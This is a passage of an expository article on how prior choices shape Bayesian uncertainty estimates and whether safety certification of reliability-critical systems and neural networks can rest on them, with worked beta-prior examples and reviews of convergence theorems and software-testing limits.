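# How Priors Shape Bayesian Uncertainty Estimates, and Whether Safety Decisions Can Rest on Them

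## Priors, posteriors and the uncertainty a model reports

Bayesian inference is a way of learning from data that represents unknown quantities with probability distributions. An analyst chooses a distribution for the unknown quantity before looking at the data, then revises it using Bayes' theorem. The width of the revised distribution describes the remaining uncertainty. Statisticians use the method in drug trials and to assess safety equipment, and machine-learning researchers apply it to neural networks.

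The prior is the starting distribution. It usually matters little when there is plenty of relevant data, but much of the reported uncertainty can come from it when data are scarce or don't cover the case at hand. Such cases are common in safety work because serious failures are rare.

### Bayes' rule

Write θ for the unknown quantity and D for the data. Bayes' rule is

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) × p(θ) / p(D)

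Here p(θ) is the prior, and p(D | θ) is the likelihood, the probability of the observed data for each possible value of θ. The left-hand side is the posterior, the distribution over θ once the data are in. The denominator p(D) averages the likelihood over the prior. It does not depend on θ and only rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. The posterior is therefore proportional to the prior times the likelihood, so a value of θ ends up probable if it was plausible beforehand and made the data likely. The rule describes how to update beliefs, but Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* that it does not specify what those beliefs should be.

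Analysts usually read two things off a posterior. A 95% credible interval is a range that contains θ with 95% posterior probability. The posterior predictive is the forecast for a new case y, averaged over every value of θ in proportion to its posterior probability:

p(y | D) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ | D) dθ

### An example: no failures in 1,000 demands

A protection system, such as the emergency shutdown of a reactor, has to act only when something else goes wrong. Engineers call each such occasion a demand. Suppose a system with an unknown probability p of failing on each demand has completed 1,000 test demands without a failure. Its observed failure rate is zero, but nobody would take that as the true value of p. *Bayesian Statistics* (Botts, 2024), a tutorial for reliability engineers, gives this situation as a reason to use Bayesian methods, because many modern systems do not fail during testing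 and classical statistics then has difficulty estimating the failure probability accurately.

The convenient prior here is the beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1). If the system fails x times in n demands, the likelihood is proportional to p^x × (1−p)^(n−x). Multiplying the two adds the exponents, so the posterior is Beta(a + x, b + n − x). The numbers a and b therefore act like counts of failures and successes that the analyst assigns to the system before the test. Botts, who writes the same update for the probability of success, found no consistent choice of a and b in published reliability studies. He suggests a = b = 1 for an analyst with no prior knowledge, which makes every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely.

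With that uniform prior and no failures in 1,000 demands, the posterior is Beta(1, 1001). Its mean is 1/1002, or about 0.001. The posterior probability that p exceeds u is (1−u)^1001, and setting this to 0.05 gives u = 0.00299. So the 95% credible interval runs from 0 to about 0.003.

| | Before the test | After 1,000 demands without failure |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of p | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 95% upper bound on p | 0.95 | 0.003 |
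| Probability that p is below 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.63 |
| Chance of no failure in the next 1,000 demands | 0.001 | 0.50 |

The last row is a posterior predictive probability. After 1,000 demands without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without a failure is only about even. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derived the same result for systems that run continuously. Under a prior meant to represent complete ignorance, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure survives another t hours with probability t₀/(t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀.

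These figures depend on the likelihood as much as on the prior. The calculation assumes that p is the same on every demand, that one outcome does not affect the next, and that the test demands resemble those the system will receive in service. A different prior would also have given a different bound for the same test record.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Even someone who knew p exactly could not say whether the next demand will fail, because the outcome itself is random. This is aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model or parameter values, such as p, and more data could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili might put 50% on each answer in both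 cases, but could resolve only the second by checking a dictionary.

The distinction does not affect the forecast for a single demand. An engineer who knew that p was exactly 1/1002 would quote the same odds of failure as the posterior predictive distribution gives. Over the next 1,000 demands, however, the chance of no failures is 37% if p is known to be 1/1002 and 50% under the posterior. The posterior includes values of p far below 1/1002 as well as some several times higher, and the lower values account for most of the failure-free runs.

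Safety assessors make the same distinction. In *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, the aleatory probability of failure is a property of the system that the assessor probably cannot know, while the epistemic probability reflects what the assessor can know from the evidence.

The line between irreducible noise and missing knowledge is less firm than the definitions suggest. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example in which two classes of data points overlap on one feature, so that no classifier could separate them, but adding a second feature removes the overlap. Uncertainty that looks like irreducible noise in one model can therefore be missing knowledge in a richer one, a point that *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) traces to the engineering reliability literature.

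More data do not always reduce epistemic uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a small counterexample with two possible inputs, 0 and 1. The label at input 0 is a fresh fair coin flip each time, while the label at input 1 is always a hidden bit J, which was set once by a fair coin flip. All the training data come from input 0, so they carry no information about J, and the forecast at input 1 stays at 50% however many examples are added. All of that uncertainty is epistemic, because anyone who knew J could predict the label with certainty. A single observation at input 1 would remove it. The 50% is the unchanged prior on J, and an analyst who started with a 90% belief that J is 1 would have forecast a 90% chance of label 1 from the same evidence.

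### Degrees of belief and calibrated frequencies

The statement that p lies below 0.003 with 95% probability expresses a degree of belief. Botts explains that on the classical view, probability means long-run frequency, and a fixed p is either in the interval or not. People who rely on a safety estimate mostly want calibration, which is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 20% of the days for which she gave a 20% chance.

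Bayes' rule gives calibrated posteriors if the likelihood is right and the prior matches the population from which the cases come, but not in general. Suppose a regulator tests many systems whose true failure probabilities p are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Among those that get through 1,000 demands without failure, 95% will have p below 0.00299. If a factory instead makes systems that all have p = 0.004, about 1.8% of them will pass the same test by luck. The same uniform prior gives these systems the same posterior, but the 0.00299 bound is wrong for every one of them.

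A classical 95% confidence bound for this test is also about 0.003, but its guarantee is different. Whatever p is, at most 5% of tests will produce a bound below p. That limit applies to all tests taken together, including those the system fails, and may not hold among the systems that passed. Checking the calibration of either kind of bound requires a class of comparable cases, so it can't be done for a one-off system.

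Ordinary neural networks also output numbers that look like probabilities. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reproduce two photographs that EfficientNet, an image-recognition network, misclassified, one as "typewriter keyboard" with 83% certainty and the other as "stone wall" with 88%. Two errors are little evidence of overconfidence, since even a perfectly calibrated classifier is wrong on 17% of the answers it gives with 83% certainty. But Arbel and colleagues list miscalibrated and overconfident estimates among the main limitations of standard deep learning, which is one reason for interest in Bayesian neural networks.

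### Bayesian neural networks and the MAP estimate

Training an ordinary network ends with one fixed number for each weight, the adjustable parameters that determine its output. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead. Bayes' rule applies as before, with the weights w in place of θ, and the forecast for a new input x is an average over them:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

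In practice, one draws several weight settings from the posterior, runs the input through the network with each, and averages the outputs. If three equally probable settings give probabilities of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.30 that a camera image contains a pedestrian, the network reports 0.73, whereas it would report 0.99 with only the first setting. The spread of the outputs across settings is the epistemic part of the uncertainty. It tends to be small on inputs like the training data but can be larger on unfamiliar inputs, where its size depends partly on the prior over the weights.

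Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network with millions of weights, so every practical method approximates it. Choosing a sensible prior over the weights is also difficult because, as Arbel and colleagues note, it is hard to tell what function a given set of weights implements.

A cheaper course is to keep only the single setting with the highest posterior density, the maximum a posteriori or MAP estimate. Taking logarithms in Bayes' rule and dropping the constant denominator gives

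w_MAP = the w that maximises log p(D | w) + log p(w)

The first term, with its sign reversed, is the usual training loss L(w). Now let the prior on each weight be a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on zero with standard deviation s. Its logarithm is −w²/(2s²) plus a constant, so finding the MAP estimate means minimising

L(w) + (1/(2s²)) × (sum of the squared weights)

The second term is a penalty on large weights. With this penalty, a step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η turns each weight w into (1 − η/s²) × w, minus η times the slope of the training loss. If s = 0.1 and η = 0.0001, each step shrinks every weight by 1%, apart from the change due to the training loss. This shrinkage is called weight decay, and practitioners often use it just to prevent overfitting. It gets stronger as the prior narrows and disappears when the prior is flat.

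On this reading, a network trained with weight decay already has a Gaussian prior. But it does not have Bayesian uncertainty because, as Arbel and colleagues stress, a point estimate skips the averaging over the posterior that distinguishes the Bayesian approach. For the earlier test record, the density of Beta(1, 1001) is highest at p = 0, so the MAP estimate is that the system never fails, which leaves out the posterior's uncertainty about the failure rate.

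### What people want the uncertainty for

The source of a system's uncertainty matters when the system can refuse to answer, wait or collect more information. If it must always answer, the source may not matter, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede to the Bayesians who treat all uncertainty alike. In *Position*, a paper in favour of Bayesian deep learning, Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024) want models in safety-critical settings to defer to a human expert whenever their uncertainty is high. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) writes in the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that a model should in effect answer "I don't know" to a request it cannot handle. A vehicle or a robot might stop instead.

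Other decisions come before deployment, when an authority has to grant or refuse a certificate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* describes an advisory annex to IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, on qualifying existing software by the number of demands or hours it has completed without failure. Such records are too short for the most demanding applications. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement for civil airliners of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. An assessor with no prior belief who wants a median time to failure of 10⁹ hours would need to see 10⁹ hours without failure, which is more than 100,000 years for a single copy. In another case, with a target of 10⁶ hours and only 1,000 hours of testing, they find that the assessor essentially has to believe in the 10⁶ figure before the test starts. They concluded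 in 1993 that no method existed for validating complex software to such levels.

Critics of prior-dependent estimates argue that a figure derived mostly from the prior restates the assessor's assumptions, and that nobody should approve a dangerous system on that basis. Defenders reply that any conclusion from scarce data depends on assumptions, and that stating them in a prior at least lets other people examine them and work out how much they matter.

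## When data overrule the prior and when they do not

The standard Bayesian answer to the complaint that priors are subjective is that their influence is temporary. As Stewart and Nielsen (2018) summarise it in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, people with sufficiently similar priors reach consensus in the long run if they see the same growing body of evidence. Theorems support this answer under certain conditions, but safety evidence often does not meet them.

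### Merging of opinions

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known theorem of this kind in 1962. Two forecasters, P and Q, watch the same endless sequence of observations, and each begins with a probability distribution over all possible sequences. The theorem assumes absolute continuity, which means that if P gives an event probability zero, so does Q. As observations accumulate, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two give to any future event shrinks to zero, except on a set of sequences to which Q initially gave probability zero. If the condition also holds with the roles exchanged, P initially gave that set probability zero too.

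QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* proves this by dividing the probability that Q gave to the observations so far by the probability that P gave them. Under absolute continuity, this ratio settles at a finite positive value. From then on, new observations barely change the ratio, so the two forecasters' predictions must have become almost the same.

The lecture simulates a sceptic, whose prior for the chance of heads is Beta(1, 8), and an optimist, whose prior is Beta(8, 1). Their first forecasts of heads are 11% and 89%. After 600 flips of a coin with a 65% chance of heads, their forecasts for the next flip are about one percentage point apart. But d_n has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23, because the two still disagree about long-run events, such as whether the eventual frequency of heads will exceed a particular value.

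Agreement takes longer when the event is rare. In 80 simulated sequences with chances of heads drawn from the sceptic's prior, the average d_n was still 0.30 after 2,000 flips. In the five slowest sequences, the chance of heads was below 0.004. The optimist's prior gave such low values almost no probability, so the optimist needed many flips to accept them. Smorodinsky's *Compatible Measures and Merging* studies a weaker kind of merging that covers only forecasts of the near future. Under either definition of merging, two forecasters can agree and both be wrong.

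### The Bernstein–von Mises theorem

A second result describes the posterior itself. Write θ̂ for the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value that makes the data most probable, and I(θ) for the Fisher information, which measures how well a single observation separates θ from nearby values. According to the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which *J. K. Ghosh's contribution to statistics* (2008) calls one of the most intriguing results in statistics, the posterior after many observations is close to a normal distribution:

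θ | D ≈ Normal(mean θ̂, variance 1/(n I(θ̂)))

For a failure probability with x failures in n demands, the large-sample approximation to the posterior has mean θ̂ = x/n and variance θ̂(1 − θ̂)/n, neither of which depends on the prior. With 20 failures in 1,000 demands, the approximation gives a mean of 0.020 and a standard deviation of 0.0044. The exact posterior under a uniform prior has a mean of 0.021 and a standard deviation of 0.0045.

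The usual version of the theorem assumes a fixed, finite number of parameters, a smooth likelihood, data that can distinguish the true value from others, and a prior with positive density around that value. The true value must also lie inside the permitted range, not at its edge. A simulation in *Semiparametric posterior limits* (2013) suggests that the approximation becomes good with several hundred to several thousand independent observations.

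That figure is for a small model. *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (2022), a review, describes a bound on the approximation error that is small only if the cube of the number of parameters is small compared with the number of observations. A model with ten parameters would then need many more than 1,000 observations, and one with a million parameters would need many more than 10¹⁸. The approximation could hold with fewer observations than the bound requires, but nobody can assume that it does for a large neural network.

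### One test record, three priors

The protection system from the earlier example, tested on 1,000 demands, shows what happens at the edge of the permitted range under three different priors for its failure probability p. The first is the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1). The second is the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), which comes from a rule designed to give equivalent answers however the analyst expresses the unknown. The third, Beta(1, 9999), suits an assessor who already expects about one failure in 10,000 demands.

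| | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(0.5, 0.5) | Beta(1, 9999) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of p after 20 failures | 0.0210 | 0.0205 | 0.0019 |
| Mean of p after no failures | 0.0010 | 0.0005 | 0.00009 |
| 95% upper bound after no failures | 0.0030 | 0.0019 | 0.00027 |
| Chance of surviving 1,000 demands, before the test | 0.001 | 0.018 | 0.91 |
| Chance of surviving the next 1,000, after no failures | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

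With 20 failures, the uniform and Jeffreys means differ by about 2%. With no failures they differ by a factor of two. The reason is that the Beta parameters act as imaginary past trials, which the posterior mean pools with the real ones:

(a + x) / (a + b + n)

An extra half of an imaginary failure changes the total very little when the test has produced 20 real failures. If it has produced none, the calculation contains only imaginary failures, and the uniform prior adds twice as many as the Jeffreys prior. The number of failures therefore matters more here than the number of demands. With one real failure in 1,000 demands, the mean under the uniform prior would be a third higher than under the Jeffreys prior, and with five it would be 9% higher.

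More testing without failures does not remove the relative gap between the two estimates. *The Bernstein-von Mises theorem and nonregular models* (2012) shows that if the true value lies on the boundary, as when a system never fails, the limiting posterior still depends on how the prior behaves near that boundary. Here each posterior mean approaches a/n, so both go to zero as n grows, but one stays twice the other.

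Beta(1, 9999) has much more influence, since it is equivalent to 10,000 imaginary trials and the test has only 1,000 real ones. A test with no failures raises the probability of surviving 1,000 demands only from 0.91 to 0.92, so almost all of the final confidence comes from the prior. Even after 20 failures, the mean failure probability is only 0.0019, a tenth of the observed rate. An assessor who saw 20 failures should question the prior, which gave that many or more a probability of about 10⁻²¹.

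Shrinking a and b towards zero removes the imaginary trials but can yield no forecast. Littlewood and Strigini found this with the equivalent prior for software that runs continuously. When there are no failures to count, the posterior has no finite total, so nobody can rescale it into probabilities.

Engineers and doctors often use the "rule of three", which takes 3/n as a 95% upper limit on an event's probability when n trials have produced no events. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, found that among the common noninformative priors only the uniform prior and one proposed by Zellner agree with this rule. The Jeffreys prior gives a limit of about 1.9/n. They also warn against treating three as an upper limit on the number of future events. Under the uniform prior, after 1,000 demands without a failure, the chance of more than three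 failures in the next 1,000 is about 6%.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* cautions that conservative upper bounds can lead to worse decisions later. Suppose a newly tested system could replace an old one known to fail on 0.2% of demands. Under the uniform prior, the new system's expected failure probability is 0.1%. A manager who uses the conservative bound of 0.3% instead will keep the old system, and should expect twice as many failures as with the new one.

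Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue that an assessor rarely has grounds for a complete prior. Choosing a convenient one adds unjustified assumptions, and when testing produces few or no failures, the conclusions are "seriously sensitive" to these assumptions. One response is to calculate the worst case, as Salako and Muhammad (2025) do in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. They find the lowest chance of future failure-free operation under any prior that fits the beliefs an assessor can defend.

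### Priors that rule out the truth

Under Bayes' rule, a value with zero prior probability also has zero posterior probability, whatever the data. Suppose an assessor is certain that a system's probability of failure per demand is at most 0.001, and spreads the prior evenly below that limit. The system then fails 20 times in 1,000 demands. The posterior concentrates just below the limit, with 95% of its probability between 0.00086 and 0.001. The observed failure rate, 0.02, is 20 times the upper end of this narrow interval.

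Absolute continuity fails in the same way when two people are certain of different things. In QuantEcon's example, one forecaster is sure that a coin has a 30% chance of heads, and the other is sure the chance is 75%. Neither learns anything from the flips, so d_n stays at 1.

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) rely on the posterior converging to the true theory of the world, so they have to assume that the prior gave this theory some weight. They note that if the true theory is not among the candidates, the posterior can still concentrate on the candidates closest to it. The posterior may then be very narrow, so a narrow posterior is no evidence that the candidates include the true theory.

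### Models with infinitely many parameters

A uniform prior on [0, 1] gives each single value probability zero, so a continuous unknown needs a looser requirement. For a coin, it is enough that the prior gives some probability to every interval around the true value. Diaconis and Freedman explain in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (1986) that this kind of condition is enough for smooth models with finitely many parameters but can fail for models with infinitely many, such as an unknown distribution over the positive integers. In 1963 Freedman had constructed a prior for that problem that gave positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true distribution, yet the posterior converged to a different one. Bayesians tended to reply that nobody would ever use such a prior.

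Diaconis and Freedman examined a prior that a statistician had proposed for actual use. The task is to estimate a quantity θ from repeated measurements X = θ + error, where the errors are symmetric around zero but their distribution is unknown. The prior over error distributions is a Dirichlet prior centred on the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails. For certain true error distributions with three peaks, the estimate of θ keeps moving between two wrong values, one on each side of the truth, no matter how many measurements are taken.

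They explain why with a simplified case. In large samples the estimate can behave as if the errors really followed a Cauchy distribution, so it goes to the value of θ that minimises the average of log(1 + (X − θ)²). Let the true θ be 0 and let each error be +a or −a with equal chance. If a is greater than 1, the average has its minima at

θ = ±√(a² − 1)

and a local maximum at 0. For a = 2 the minima are at ±1.73. After 100 measurements, half of each sign, the Cauchy likelihood at either of these points is about five billion times its value at the truth. A slight imbalance in the sample determines which side wins, which is why the estimate keeps switching. The ordinary average of the measurements would have converged to 0.

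Diaconis and Freedman argue that the estimate does converge if the true error density rises to a single peak and then falls. But whether estimates converge can also depend on details of the prior that look harmless. In *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1998), each person has an infinite list of yes-or-no attributes, and a numerical response depends on them through an unknown function. The prior is a mixture over how many of the attributes matter. If the priors on the functions in the mixture are normal, the estimates converge to the truth for every function. They usually don't if those priors are flat, which an analyst might choose to avoid influencing the answer.

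Joseph Doob proved in the 1940s that the posterior converges to the truth for all parameter values except a set to which the prior gives probability zero. A committed Bayesian can therefore reply that people who believe their priors need not worry. Diaconis and Freedman accept this for anyone who really has a sharply defined prior. They warn analysts who choose a prior for mathematical convenience, as people usually do in models with many parameters. They conclude that in such problems "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have." They expect similar behaviour in large finite samples but do not work out how large its effects would be, so their theorems give no error rate for any particular neural network.

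### A sensor that always read zero

Data can also leave the prior on a quantity unchanged in a very simple model, as in Young's hidden-bit example. The same thing happens in linear regression when one input never varies.

Suppose a model predicts y from two sensor readings:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + noise

The noise has variance σ², and the weights have independent normal priors with mean 0 and variance s². In every training case the second sensor read zero. The term w₂x₂ was therefore always zero, the likelihood does not contain w₂, and Bayes' rule returns its prior unchanged:

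p(w₁, w₂ | D) = p(w₁ | D) × p(w₂)

When the second sensor reads c in service, the variance of the forecast is

σ² + x₁² × Var(w₁ | D) + c²s²

The last term depends only on the new reading and the prior. If σ = 1 and x₁ was either 1 or −1 in each of 10,000 training cases, the posterior variance of w₁ is about 0.0001. The table gives the standard deviation of the forecast at x₁ = 1 in this example.

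| Prior standard deviation s | Second sensor reads 0 | Second sensor reads 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 3.16 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 30.0 |

The three models are practically identical on cases like those in training, so held-out data from the same source would not show which is right. If the true value of w₂ is 2, a reading of 3 shifts the outcome by 6. That shift is nearly six standard deviations under the narrowest prior and a fifth of one under the widest. The MAP estimate sets w₂ to zero and includes no uncertainty about it.

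An analyst could instead use a prior in which the weights are correlated, perhaps because the sensors are of the same type. Learning w₁ would then reduce the variance of w₂, to about 19% of its prior value if the correlation is 0.9. The posterior for w₂ would differ from its prior, but the size of the change would come from the assumed correlation, which the analyst cannot test with the data.

More training cases of the same kind would not reduce the variance of w₂. When s = 1, the first 10,000 cases left it at 1, but one case with a reading of 3 would cut it to about 0.1. Image networks have the same problem with pixels that never vary in the training pictures.

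### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

In the early 1990s two pairs of researchers worked out what these limits mean for software in aircraft and nuclear plants. Littlewood and Strigini gave the failure rate per hour a gamma prior, with parameters a and b that act as imaginary failures and imaginary hours of operation. After t₀ hours without failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is

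((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a

A prior with a = 0.11 and b = 837 is sufficient for the target of a median time to failure of 10⁶ hours after 10³ hours of failure-free testing. Before the test, this prior already gives the system a 46% chance of surviving 10⁶ hours, and the test raises that to 50%. Another sufficient prior, with a = 0.5 and b = 332,333, gives a 49.9% chance before the test and 50% after it.

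A developer's past record gives only limited support for such confidence before the test. Littlewood and Strigini treated each earlier project as an independent trial that either met its reliability target or did not. An assessor who starts from ignorance and has seen n successes in n projects should give the next project a probability of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92%, which leaves a substantial chance, about 8%, that the new system will miss its target. They considered even this estimate optimistic, because software projects differ and few developers can document that their earlier products met such targets.

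Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, reached a similar conclusion at NASA without using priors. A failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight implies a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Observing one failure would take an average of 1.1 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000. They thought testing more than ten copies of a fault-tolerant system would rarely be affordable.

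Fixing faults during the test does not save enough time. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the rate of improvement of six experimental programs to a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. Even if a program received one input per minute in service and testing ran 1,000 times faster, finding the last bug that had to be fixed to reach the target would take between 19 and 66 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that faults causing frequent failures tend to appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the system less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

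Redundancy can produce a very low estimate of failure probability, but only by assuming that failures are independent. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, each version fails once in a million executions, and the system fails only when at least two versions fail together. If failures are independent, the system's failure probability is about 3 × 10⁻¹² per execution, or 10⁻⁸ per hour at one execution per second. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the hourly figure could be anything from 0 to about 10⁻². Showing that joint failures are rare enough would require measuring probabilities as small as the original target, which brings back the original testing problem. Experiments that Littlewood and Strigini cite found that separately written versions do improve reliability, but by much less than independence would imply, partly because different programmers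 make similar mistakes.

The choice between noninformative priors makes little difference here, because it changes the amount of testing required by a factor of about two, while feasible tests fall short of what the targets require by several orders of magnitude. Classical confidence bounds give much the same answer. For more modest targets, testing can be enough. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which nobody could assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software. Under a uniform prior, about 30,000 demands without failure give a 95% probability that the failure rate is below that level.

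In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the question twenty years later and found their basic message still valid. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests feasible, but confidence then depended more on whether the test equipment and the answer-checking program were correct. They also denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit. What an assessor can establish depends on the system and the evidence about it, and changes with technology.

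### Which safety questions the prior decides

The same record can be long enough to overrule the prior on one question but far too short on another. A vehicle fleet might have had enough minor collisions to measure their rate well, but no fatal ones. The prior would then hardly affect the estimated collision rate but largely determine the estimated fatality rate. Zhao and colleagues give 10⁻¹⁰ fatalities per mile as an example of a likely target. With a uniform prior, a 95% upper bound at that level would require about 30 billion miles without a death.

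The time horizon also matters. The next table gives the chance of no failure over different numbers of future demands, again after 1,000 demands without a failure.

| Future demands | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(0.5, 0.5) | Beta(1, 9999) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 10,000 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.52 |

An operator who needs a 95% chance of surviving the next ten demands can approve the system under any of these priors. If the requirement is a 90% chance of surviving the next 1,000, only the assessor with Beta(1, 9999) would approve it. The decision then depends on whether there is good evidence for the 10,000 imaginary trials in that prior, and the 1,000 real trials are too few to settle that. The prior matters just as much for failure rates so low that the test would probably produce no failures, for conditions that never occurred in training, and for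 the chance that a system and its backup fail together when nobody has observed a joint failure.

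## Whether any prior is neutral

When the data are too scarce to outweigh the prior, an analyst might look for a prior that adds no information. Statisticians have proposed several rules for constructing one. Each gives answers that stay the same under some, but not all, changes to how the analyst sets up the problem.

### The principle of indifference

The oldest rule is the principle of indifference, which Laplace used long before John Maynard Keynes named it in 1921. It assigns equal probability to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them, so each face of a die gets 1/6. The result depends on how the analyst lists the possibilities. Someone who knows nothing about the faults in a program might list "no faults" and "some faults" and give each a probability of 1/2. Someone else might list every number of faults from zero to nine and give "no faults" 1/10.

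For a continuous unknown, the choice of list becomes a choice of scale. Take the protection system with failure probability p. Treating all values of p alike leads to the uniform prior of the earlier examples. But engineers usually discuss such probabilities in powers of ten, and an equally ignorant engineer could treat the range from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ as no less likely than the range from 10⁻³ to 10⁻². That prior is uniform in log p. A prior cannot be uniform on both scales, because changing from p to another quantity φ (a reparametrisation) multiplies the density by a factor:

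density of φ = density of p × |dp/dφ|

A prior uniform in p puts 90% of its probability above 0.1 and 99% above 0.01. A prior uniform in log p has a density proportional to 1/p. The integral of 1/p down to zero is infinite, so this prior needs a lower limit, such as one in a billion.

The system now completes 1,000 demands without a failure, which has likelihood (1−p)^1000. Under the uniform prior, the posterior probability that p is below one in a million is

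∫₀^(10⁻⁶) (1−p)^1000 dp / ∫₀^1 (1−p)^1000 dp = 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1001 ≈ 0.001

Under the logarithmic prior, it is

∫_(10⁻⁹)^(10⁻⁶) (1−p)^1000 (1/p) dp / ∫_(10⁻⁹)^1 (1−p)^1000 (1/p) dp ≈ 6.91 / 13.24 ≈ 0.52

In the numerator, (1−p)^1000 is almost exactly 1, which leaves ln(1,000), or 6.91. The denominator is ln(1,000,000,000) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1000), or 20.72 − 7.49.

So two analysts who both claim ignorance and have seen the same test give probabilities of 0.1% and 52%. The second figure also depends on the prior's lower limit, rising to 69% if the limit is 10⁻¹² and falling to 27% if it is 10⁻⁷. The test can't be used to choose the limit, because a system that fails once in ten million demands and one that fails once in a trillion would both almost certainly pass. The first analyst wouldn't discover the problem by cutting the uniform prior off at 0.1 instead of 1, because the posterior would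 barely change.

### Jeffreys' rule

In 1946 the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule for choosing priors that gives equivalent answers whatever scale the parameter is expressed on. It makes the prior density proportional to the square root of I(θ), the Fisher information from the Bernstein–von Mises theorem.

For a single demand, let x be 1 if the system fails and 0 if it works. The log-likelihood is

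x log p + (1−x) log(1−p)

Its second derivative is −x/p² − (1−x)/(1−p)². The Fisher information is the average of this with the sign reversed. Since x averages p,

I(p) = 1/p + 1/(1−p) = 1/(p(1−p))

The square root is p^(−1/2) × (1−p)^(−1/2), which is the shape of Beta(0.5, 0.5).

The rule works on any scale because the information about φ is I(p) × (dp/dφ)². Its square root contains the factor |dp/dφ| that a change of scale requires, so an analyst who applies the rule to log p and converts back to p gets the same prior. This prior is flat on one scale, φ = arcsin √p, where a demand is equally informative whatever the true value of p.

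| Prior for p | Probability that p < 10⁻⁶, before the test | The same, after 1,000 demands without failure | 95% upper bound after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 0.0030 |
| Jeffreys | 0.06% | 3.6% | 0.0019 |
| Uniform in log p, from 10⁻⁹ | 33% | 52% | 0.0004 |

The drawback of this invariance is that the prior depends on the design of the experiment. Suppose a system fails once, on the 1,000th demand. If the engineers had planned exactly 1,000 demands, Jeffreys' rule gives a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior and a posterior mean of 0.0015 for the failure probability p. If they had planned to stop at the first failure, the Fisher information is 1/(p²(1−p)), the prior is proportional to p^(−1) × (1−p)^(−1/2), and the posterior mean is 0.0010. Many Bayesians object to this difference because the system behaved identically in both cases and the engineers' intentions are not evidence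 about it.

Analysts of nuclear plant risk in the United States commonly use the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), for equipment that has rarely or never failed. This in effect adds half a failure to the record. They follow this convention so that two analysts with the same record report the same number, and they can do so without believing that the prior describes real pumps and valves.

### Reference priors and maximum entropy

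Jeffreys' rule can give badly wrong answers when there are many unknowns. Suppose an instrument takes one reading of each of 100 quantities, with a normal error of standard deviation 1. The rule gives a flat prior on each quantity, so each posterior is a normal distribution centred on the reading. Suppose also that the true values are all zero and we want to estimate the sum of the squares of the 100 quantities. The squared readings add up to about 100, and each posterior variance adds another 1, so the posterior mean of the sum is about 200. The posterior standard deviation is about 24, which puts the true sum, zero, about eight standard deviations below the mean.

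José Bernardo introduced reference priors in 1979, partly to deal with such cases. A reference prior maximises the information that the data are expected to add about one chosen quantity, in the limit of endless repetitions of the experiment. With a single unknown and a smooth likelihood, the result is the Jeffreys prior. With several unknowns, the analyst must first choose which matters most, and the prior can change with that choice. Two people with the same data and likelihood may therefore need different reference priors if they ask different questions.

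The physicist Edwin Jaynes started from known constraints instead. His principle of maximum entropy selects, among all distributions that satisfy the constraints, the one with the largest value of

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

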